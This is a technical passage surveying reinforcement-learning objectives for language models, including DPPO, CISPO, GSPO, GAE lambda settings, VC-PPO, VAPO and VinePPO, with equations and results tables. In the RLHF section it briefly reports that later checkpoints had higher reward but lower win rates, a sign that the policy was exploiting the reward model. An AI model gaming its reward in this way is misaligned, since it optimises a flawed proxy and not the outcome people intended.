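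DPPO keeps PPO's one-sided rule but tests the divergence instead of the ratio. It drops a token's gradient if the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the gradient would push the token's probability further from its value under the rollout policy. It always keeps a gradient that pushes the probability back toward that value. TR-PPO, from the control experiments, used a similar rule that also tested the divergence in a state.

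Computing the full divergence would require storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The *binary approximation* groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. This reduces the total variation to $|p' - p|$ for the sampled token, and the software already has both probabilities.

This approximation still uses the probability of only one token, so it can miss changes among the others, though it never overestimates the total variation. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of three actions went from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.22, 0.779 and 0.001, the binary measure for the first action is 0.02, but the total variation is 0.40. Qi and colleagues therefore also tried tracking the 20 most probable tokens, which held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one RLHF run. This worked no better than the binary version, so the missed changes probably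 matter little in practice.

The practical difference from PPO is clearest in the range within which a token's probability can move before its gradient disappears:

| Rollout probability | PPO, ratio 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, $\delta = 0.15$ | DPPO, $\delta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
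| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 |

At $\delta = 0.2$, DPPO is at least as permissive as PPO for every token, and it would not block the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 that motivated it. A threshold of 0.15 would block it, as would the version that uses KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05, which stops the fall at about 0.92. Qi and colleagues used 0.15 in their small stability test and 0.2 in most of their larger runs with total variation. Any gain in those larger runs must therefore come mainly from giving rare tokens more room to change, rather than from restraining common ones.

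### The stability test

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. Each batch had eight responses to each of 64 problems, and the researchers updated the model four times per batch. They used the low-precision BF16 number format to expose numerical problems.

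Several of the methods use *truncated importance sampling*, which caps the ratio that multiplies a token's gradient. Others measure how far the policy has moved from a *recomputed* policy, which consists of the probabilities the training software calculates for the rollout model.

| Method | Which gradients it drops | Cap on ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with importance weights | None | None | Collapsed |
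| CISPO | None | 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL | PPO's rule, relative to the recomputed policy | None | Collapsed |
| MiniRL with truncation | PPO's rule, relative to the recomputed policy | 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| DPPO | Divergence from the rollout policy | None | Stable, with nearly perfect reward |
| DPPO, decoupled | Divergence from the recomputed policy | None | Collapsed |

Even with a very low learning rate, training needed a limit on how far the policy could move from the one that generated the text. The decoupled objective, which measures this change from a recomputed policy, had worked well in video games. With language models, however, that measurement leaves out the numerical disagreement between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model, and the disagreement grew until training failed. Skipping the recomputation also saves about 25% of the training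 compute.

The researchers then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. They started from the unrestricted policy gradient and dropped a token's gradient only if the response had a below-average reward and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training. A threshold of 0.8 did not, and neither did a threshold of 0.5 when the fall was measured from the recomputed policy. The harmful updates never made up more than 0.5% of all updates. Removing them prevented the collapse, so they were a cause of it. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns a high probability can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

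This result is weaker evidence for using total variation instead of the ratio. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a fall of 0.5 at least halves it, giving a ratio of 0.5 or less. Ordinary clipping at 0.8 would therefore have dropped all of these updates, provided it computed the ratio against the rollout policy. The test also included GRPO with exactly this kind of clipping, and Qi and colleagues do not list it among the methods that collapsed.

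### How clipping affects rare tokens

The case against the ratio is stronger on learning speed. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and found that most clipped tokens had a rollout probability below about 0.15. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "However", as well as ordinary words such as "the".

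Removing the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the smaller model learn considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's choices varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but the model's choices then lost their variety and its reward fell. Removing both limits, as DPPO does for rare tokens, made learning fast and stable.

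### Larger runs and human preferences

Qi and colleagues next trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems, in five configurations. The 30-billion-parameter model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Tiny numerical differences between generation and training can send the same token to different subnetworks, so developers often record the choices made during generation and replay them in training.

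DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with better results in all five configurations. GRPO collapsed when training started from a model that already produced long reasoning. CISPO collapsed on the 30-billion-parameter base model without replay, and its AIME 2025 score declined on the 8-billion-parameter model. DPPO without replay beat the other methods even when they used replay. Every method in these runs capped the ratio at 5, so DPPO's loss differed from CISPO's only in its mask. The results show that training with truncation can remain stable if a mask is present, although truncation had made things worse in the small test.

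DPPO was less sensitive to its settings than GRPO. Thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 for total variation gave similar results, as did thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15 for KL divergence.

Learned reward models gave a similar picture. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher level, both on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For the Qwen3 model, the researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat responses:

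| Model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 59.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 72.2% | 77.1% | 1,756 |
| DPPO, 150 steps | 79.9% | 80.9% | 2,003 |

They report results from step 150 because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower win rates, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. Optimizing an imperfect reward faster therefore helps only up to a point. The experiment shows that DPPO's looser limits can speed up RLHF. It does not show that RLHF needs a limit for stability, and Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping from their shorter runs without harm.

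### Refinements of the divergence test

DPPO applies the same threshold at every position. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that early changes matter more because more text depends on them. In a 1,000-token response, a change at the first token can affect 999 later tokens, but a change at token 900 can affect only 100.

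CPPO, the method Mao and colleagues propose, sets stricter limits near the start of a response. It also limits the weighted average divergence of all the text up to each point, so large divergence early in a response leaves less room for change later. Capping this average at half the per-token limit halves the worst-case penalty in the bound, though the penalty still grows with the square of the response length. Mao and colleagues report that CPPO had the best average scores on AIME 2024 to 2026 across several model sizes. They used the same divergence estimate for all the token-level methods, so the comparison tests where to allow change rather than how to measure it.

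Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, address the abrupt cutoff. Like PPO, DPPO removes the gradient of a token that has gone too far but does nothing to bring it back. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w = 1 - s\,\frac{|p' - p|}{\delta},$$

where $s$ is 1 if the gradient pushes the probability away from its rollout value and −1 if it pushes it back. The weight shrinks to zero at the limit and is negative beyond it, which reverses the gradient. The rollback method for control policies used a similar correction, but based on the ratio.

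The choice of measure matters even more with a smooth penalty. For the rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, DRPO with $\delta = 0.2$ gives a weight of 0.95. Simple Policy Optimization, which applies the same idea to the ratio, gives a weight of −494 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, so this one token could dominate the update. Yao and colleagues report that DRPO improved stability and efficiency across model sizes, architectures and numerical precisions. Both follow-up papers share authors with the original DPPO work, so they do not independently confirm it.

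### Changing the limits, the weights or the unit

Other developers noticed the problem with rare tokens earlier and kept the ratio. *DAPO* (2025) introduced the simplest change, *Clip-Higher*, which sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately, usually with an upper limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2. According to *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aim is to keep responses diverse and avoid *entropy collapse*, in which the model's probabilities become too concentrated on a few tokens for it to explore. This is consistent with the finding in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that clipping at the upper limit reduces entropy.

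However, even with a higher limit, the largest allowed increase is still proportional to the token's starting probability. If each batch raised a useful token's probability exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 1.2, 16 with a limit of 1.28, and three under DPPO with $\delta = 0.2$.

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits the weight of a token's gradient but never removes it. For a cap $m$, the token's contribution to the gradient is

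$$\min(\rho_t, m)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

If the probability of the token "Wait" rises from 0.01 to 0.015 in a good response, its ratio is 1.5. PPO drops the token's gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 5 keeps it with a weight of 1.5. Lambert describes the cap as a trade between bias and variance, since it introduces some bias but prevents extreme weights.

The MiniMax researchers made 16 updates per batch and found that words such as "However" and "Wait" had often passed the clipping limit after the first update, so they contributed nothing to the other 15. Raising the upper limit helped less in this setting. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MiniMax's CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept the method for its later models.

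GSPO, from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), clips whole responses because the reward also applies to a whole response. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that each become 1% more probable, the geometric mean is 1.01, while the product is about 21,000. Taking the mean lets one clipping range work for responses of different lengths, but that range has to be very narrow. A single token with a ratio of 100 raises the mean to 1.005 in a 1,000-token response and to 1.009 in a 500-token one. If both responses had positive advantages, a limit between those values would keep the longer one and drop every token of the shorter one. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit.

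GSPO seems to help by choosing which responses to drop. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without its sequence-level importance weights on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

### Why CISPO succeeded at scale and failed in DPPO's tests

The largest comparison of these losses comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths problems. They fitted a curve to each run's success rate $R$ after $h$ GPU-hours,

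$$R(h) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (h_{1/2}/h)^b}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting rate, $R_\infty$ is the predicted ceiling, $h_{1/2}$ is the compute at which training has made half its total gain, and a larger $b$ means a steeper rise. These parameters distinguish methods that learn quickly from methods that eventually reach a higher level.

In their initial comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, CISPO and GSPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss, with CISPO slightly ahead later in training. CISPO worked about equally well with caps based on settings of 4, 5 and 8, whereas changing DAPO's upper limit changed its ceiling. Small changes to GSPO's clipping range made little difference once the researchers had found the right scale, but several GSPO runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger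 mixture-of-experts model.

Khatri and colleagues then built a full recipe, ScaleRL, around CISPO. When they replaced only its loss with DAPO's and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling was about the same, but CISPO was more efficient ($b = 2.01$ compared with 1.77). CISPO's lead in the initial comparison therefore depended partly on the rest of the recipe. Still, ScaleRL trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps without collapsing, which is strong evidence against a general claim that language models need a mask to train stably.

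Several differences could explain why CISPO failed for Qi and colleagues:

- **Numerical precision.** ScaleRL computes the final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, which reduces their disagreement. In the initial recipe, this change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The stability test instead used BF16 to make such problems visible. Precision is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing the fix from the full recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did hurt the mixture-of-experts model.
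- **Age of the samples.** ScaleRL sends each updated model to the generators immediately, even partway through a response, and lets training get at most eight steps ahead. The stability test made four updates from a fixed batch. But ScaleRL reached a similar ceiling with eight updates per fixed batch, so reuse alone doesn't explain the collapse either.
- **Choice of problems.** The stability test trained on the same 1,460 problems towards perfect accuracy. Once seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −7/8, and many of its tokens are probably ones that the model considers likely. Penalizing such tokens caused the collapse. ScaleRL stops using a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, which should make these updates rarer. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it.
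- **Batch size.** ScaleRL used at least 512 responses per update, compared with 128 in the stability test, so one bad response had less influence.

These safeguards may also substitute for one another. Khatri and colleagues removed them one at a time, so the remaining ones could still have protected the run. Before combining the safeguards, they added CISPO to the basic recipe, and training became unstable after about 7,000 GPU-hours instead of about 3,500, still far short of 100,000. They linked many of these failures to responses cut off at the length limit, which a token-level mask does not directly address.

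CISPO thus seems to work without a mask when the rest of the system keeps harmful updates rare. A mask is most useful when the system cannot do so, for example because it uses low precision or a mixture-of-experts model without replay. A mask is also easy to combine with CISPO's cap. *MiniMax-M1* includes an optional mask in its general formula, and DPPO's larger runs used both.

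## Generalized advantage estimation over tokens

The advantage sets the direction and weight of each token's gradient. PPO calculates it from the rewards and the critic's predictions using generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE's parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate depends on the critic. The usual value of 0.95 comes from control tasks and contributed to PPO's collapse on long chains of reasoning.

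### From one-step errors to a weighted sum

Suppose the critic predicts $V(s_t)$ before a token and $V(s_{t+1})$ after it, and the token earns the reward $R_t$. The *one-step error* is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The one-step error is unrelated to the limit $\delta$ on policy change. It equals the token's advantage on average if the critic is exact, but any inaccuracy in $V(s_{t+1})$ carries over directly into the estimate.

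Adding up $k$ of these errors gives an estimate that uses $k$ real rewards before it turns to the critic:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i R_{t+i} - V(s_t) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}).$$

The critic's intermediate predictions cancel. A larger $k$ makes the estimate less dependent on the critic but usually noisier, because it includes more of the random outcomes that follow.

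GAE averages the estimates for every $k$, with weights of $1-\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on. When a response ends, the estimate that uses all the remaining rewards takes all the remaining weight. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average therefore simplifies to

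$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The recursion $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$ gives every advantage in one pass from the last token to the first. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the one-step error $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total remaining reward minus the critic's prediction at token $t$.

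### Four tokens with a critic

The earlier four-token response had rewards of −0.02, 0.01, −0.05 and 1.0, made up of KL terms and a final score. Suppose the critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Advantage at $\lambda = 0$ (one-step error) | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
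| 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.387 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | −0.19 | 0.323 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second token's estimated advantage changes from negative to positive at a $\lambda$ of about 0.43. At $\lambda = 0$ it is negative because the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.4, so training would make the token less probable. At $\lambda = 1$ it is positive because the rewards from that point on came to 0.96, above the predicted 0.6. The one-, two- and three-step advantage estimates are −0.19, 0.16 and 0.36. With $\lambda = 0.95$, their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, which gives a weighted average of 0.323.

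Whether the two signs are correct depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic was accurate, the second token made the response worse and the third repaired it, but if the prediction of 0.4 was wrong, the second token may have done no harm.

Even at $\lambda = 1$, the critic determines how credit differs between neighbouring tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that when a token earns no reward of its own, its advantage exceeds the next token's by the change in the critic's prediction.

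The order of the updates also matters. In the 2015 paper that introduced GAE, Schulman and colleagues computed the advantages before fitting the critic to the new batch. A critic fitted first could have memorized the outcomes. If the critic in the example had learned to predict 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 and 1.0, all four errors would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the response.

### What γ and λ do

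In the final formula, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both reduce the weight of later errors, but $\gamma$ also appears inside each error and determines what the critic predicts. Schulman and colleagues explain that a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient however accurate the critic is, because it replaces the real goal with one that undervalues distant rewards. A $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate. With an exact critic, the error at each token already contains that token's whole effect on the expected reward. The later errors average to zero whichever token the model chose, so reducing their weight removes only noise.

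Schulman and colleagues found that $\lambda$ worked best at lower values than $\gamma$. They think this is probably because lowering $\lambda$ causes much less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best ranges were 0.96 to 0.99 for $\lambda$ and 0.99 to 0.995 for $\gamma$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 caused too much bias and gave poor results.

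*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes $\gamma = 1$ as the common choice for language models. This avoids the penalty that discounting places on long responses, which Tran and colleagues describe. Even a perfect critic would not remove that penalty. If two solutions are equally likely to be correct, a discounted critic should give the longer one a lower value, and training would favour the shorter one. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda$ is the only control over bias and variance.

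### How the final reward fades with length

When the only reward is a final score $R$, the advantage of a token $n$ tokens before the last one is

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^n R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The actual outcome has a weight of $\lambda^n$, and the critic's later predictions have the rest.

| Tokens until the last one | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ |
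|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.00005 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the correctness of a 1,000-token solution has almost no direct effect on the advantages of its opening tokens. Correctness can influence them only through the critic, if the critic has learned from earlier responses that such an opening tends to succeed.

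The same arithmetic applies to control, where an episode could last 2,000 steps, but the rewards are different. The weights at $\lambda = 0.95$ add up to 20, so GAE has an effective horizon of about 20 steps. The simulated walker earned a reward for its forward speed at every step, so 20 steps provided 20 measurements of how well it was walking. In text, the rewards over 20 tokens are usually only KL terms, or zero if the developers have removed the KL penalty.

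### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues reported the collapse in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on competition mathematics. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and was unlikely to score short responses higher, so they looked for the cause in the advantages. Earlier tokens tended to have higher advantages because the critic, a copy of a reward model, predicted more reward as a response grew.

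A bonus that depends only on a token's position acts as a baseline, so it should not change what the model learns on average. It does harm when the model's choice affects the length. Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct whatever its length, but the critic's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over 400 tokens, or 0.001 per token. If the model answers immediately, the advantage of stopping averages 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it continues, the next token's advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ averages only about 0.02, because it sums errors of 0.001 with weights that total 20. Training therefore favours stopping, although both choices succeed equally often. At $\lambda = 1$, both advantages would average 0.4 and the preference would disappear.

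The low $\lambda$ also makes it harder for the critic to correct its errors. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* notes that many implementations train the critic towards $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, so its targets use the same $\lambda$ as the policy's advantages. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic learns mainly from its own predictions. If the critic were a table with one entry per position, the effect of the final reward would spread back only about 20 tokens in each round of training. A neural network can generalize across positions, so it may learn faster, but Yuan and colleagues warn that training it on its own predictions tends to be unstable.

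Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines the two changes described earlier, critic pretraining and a separate $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic, which they call *decoupled GAE*. During pretraining, the critic's loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the right scale and the slow phase as it learning which tokens help. With the pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

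Decoupled GAE largely restores the original way of training the critic. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues fitted their critic to the discounted rewards observed after each state, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. They also tried targets with a lower $\lambda$ and noticed no difference in performance. The shared $\lambda$ of 0.95 that caused problems in text therefore did not come from their findings.

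When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions for later states can bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues claim that any critic can be used in the policy's formula without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline, not the predictions for later states.

### What VC-PPO's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues ran their detailed comparisons with a context of about 8,000 tokens. They tested on AIME problems, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and programming problems from Codeforces. The scores are percentages for a single attempt.

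| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | Critic's $\lambda$ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 1 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 1 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 1 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 | – | – |

The two changes together raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to over 41. With a context of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9, though the two methods were within a point of each other on GPQA and Codeforces.

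The policy did well with $\lambda$ at 0.95 even though most tokens then received almost none of the final reward directly. The critic, trained on actual outcomes, had evidently learned enough to pass on some information about the reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic can tolerate noisy targets because it learns by regression, while noise harms a policy gradient more.

The experiments don't cleanly separate the two changes. The paper lists a version of VC-PPO "without decoupled GAE", but its scores on AIME and GPQA are identical to those in the row with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. This version therefore appears to raise $\lambda$ for the policy rather than lower it for the critic.

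The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100, and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that 150 steps caused overfitting.

### A λ that depends on length

*VAPO*, from the same company a month later, keeps both changes and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of each response. A fixed $\lambda$ looks the same number of tokens ahead in every response, which the ByteDance researchers consider too noisy for short responses and too dependent on the critic for long ones. They instead make the total of GAE's weights proportional to the response length $\ell$:

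$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha \ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so GAE looks ahead over about 5% of the response.

| Response length | $\lambda$ | Tokens GAE looks ahead | Final reward's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
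| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The formula raises $\lambda$ above 0.95 for responses longer than 400 tokens and lowers it for shorter ones, but the final reward still has almost no weight at the beginning of a response. Wei and colleagues show that the weight at the first token of a long response approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is about two in a billion when $\alpha$ is 0.05. *VAPO* criticizes fixed $\lambda$ because the final reward's weight is only 0.006 after 100 tokens, but its own formula gives that reward far less weight at the first token of a 100-token response. The final reward directly influences only tokens near the end, and its weight is already down to about 0.37 for a token 5% of the response length from the end.

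The ByteDance researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and removed the changes one at a time. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
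| VAPO without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| VAPO without an extra loss for imitating correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three largest drops in score came from removing the changes to the critic and to GAE. Without critic pretraining, the model collapsed much as it did under ordinary PPO, so using a critic target with $\lambda = 1$ did not make up for a bad initialization. The drops total 123 points, but the full method scores only 55 points higher than ordinary PPO, so several changes must depend on one another, and the drops can't be added up to divide the credit among them.

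The full VAPO method peaked at scores of 60 to 61 in three separate runs, above the published scores of 50 for DAPO and 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model of the same size. These differences can't be attributed to the critic alone, because VAPO's extra imitation loss added about six points.

The benefit of a length-dependent $\lambda$ is harder to reconcile with VC-PPO's results. VAPO scored 15 points lower without it, yet VC-PPO scored almost the same with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 as with 0.99. The two papers used different training recipes, and VAPO's formula also lowers $\lambda$ for short responses, which VC-PPO's comparison did not test.

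### Whether 0.95 was ever right for text

Work on control favored a low $\lambda$ because rewards accumulate over an episode and make the total very noisy. Yuan and colleagues doubt that this reasoning applies to training the critic on a single final score, but even a single score makes the policy's advantage estimates noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, a word that barely affects its chance of success has a true advantage of about zero, but at $\lambda = 1$ its estimate is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on what the model writes later. With an accurate critic, a lower $\lambda$ removes most of this noise.

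VC-PPO found that a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 clearly beat 1, which seems to support a low $\lambda$, but it tested no values between 0.99 and 1. Across 8,000 tokens, even 0.99 reduces the final reward's weight to about $10^{-35}$. The experiment therefore compared policies that relied on the critic for nearly all their advantages at early tokens with one that used it only as a baseline.

*Le Critique* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on R1 compared only $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 1$, and tests a value between them. With $\lambda = 0.999888$, the first token of an 8,192-token response keeps 40% of the final reward's weight. Averaged over two runs, this setting earned considerably more reward than $\lambda = 1$ on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks.

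Wei and colleagues tested a wider range using VAPO's formula with larger values of $\alpha$. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write maths solutions of up to 4,096 tokens and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks and three training runs. At the maximum length, their settings give a $\lambda$ of 0.9976, 0.9995 and 0.9998, so the final reward's weight at the first token is about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51.

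| Responses per update | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 64 | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

Relying heavily on the critic made little difference with small batches but lowered scores by more than a point with batches of 256 responses or more. A larger batch averages out noise but not the critic's errors, so this is what one would expect if those errors were biasing the gradient. Heavy reliance on the critic still lowered scores when Wei and colleagues gave it the reference solution, which made its predictions more accurate towards the end of a response.

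The two larger values of $\alpha$ performed nearly equally in maths, and neither was consistently better when a 4-billion-parameter model learned to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Wei and colleagues tried $\lambda = 1$ only in control tasks, where it matched $\alpha = 1.5$ almost exactly.

These results suggest choosing $\lambda$ according to the length of the text. For the 24-token continuations in the first RLHF experiments, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 is equivalent to an $\alpha$ of 0.83, which is between the two values that worked best in maths. For a 4,096-token solution, it is equivalent to an $\alpha$ of 0.005, a twentieth of the lowest value that Wei and colleagues tested. The default from control tasks was therefore probably reasonable for the short texts of early RLHF and became a poor choice as responses grew to thousands of tokens.

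## When a learned critic is worth its cost

A learned critic can justify its compute by providing a good baseline for each prompt or by identifying which tokens raised or lowered the chance of success. Direct measurements suggest that ordinary critics provide useful baselines but evaluate individual steps poorly.

### Telling good steps from bad

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, compared a critic's predictions with the real chances of success of DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the MATH problems. To measure the value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted the correct answers. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to 65% during training. The critic still sometimes gave high values to hopeless solutions or low values to promising ones. Its errors grew towards the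 end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed.

They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic was hardly better. The best of the five may lead by very little, since most steps barely change the chance of success, but estimates from nine fresh continuations still identified it far more reliably than the critic did.

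Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, ran a similar check on PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and Qwen3-8B-Base. They measured the value at nine points in each response, using 128 continuations per point, and recorded whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured value between neighbouring points. The directions matched 50.34% of the time after 100 training steps and 45.91% after 500, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one response, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" reduced the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

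Sampling noise in the measured values explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. In a separate test, a standard critic scored only 51% even on changes larger than one standard error. If all the measured changes were noise, about 32% would be that large, but at the last PPO checkpoint 67% were.

### Replacing the critic with fresh continuations

VinePPO discards the critic and estimates values by sampling during training. At the start of each reasoning step, the current model writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start, and every token in the step shares that advantage. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not include them in the policy gradient.

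These estimates are unbiased but imprecise. When the true value is 0.5, the standard error with nine continuations is 0.17. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that 70% to 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value. But the average of nine pass-or-fail results is always a multiple of 1/9, so no estimate can be within 0.05 of 0.5. The high accuracy must come largely from steps where success or failure is already nearly certain.

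VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and the easier GSM8K problems. All the methods trained on the same number of responses, not counting the extra continuations. Each VinePPO iteration took longer than a PPO iteration, but the model needed fewer of them:

| Model | Time per iteration, relative to PPO | Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
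|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3 times less |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

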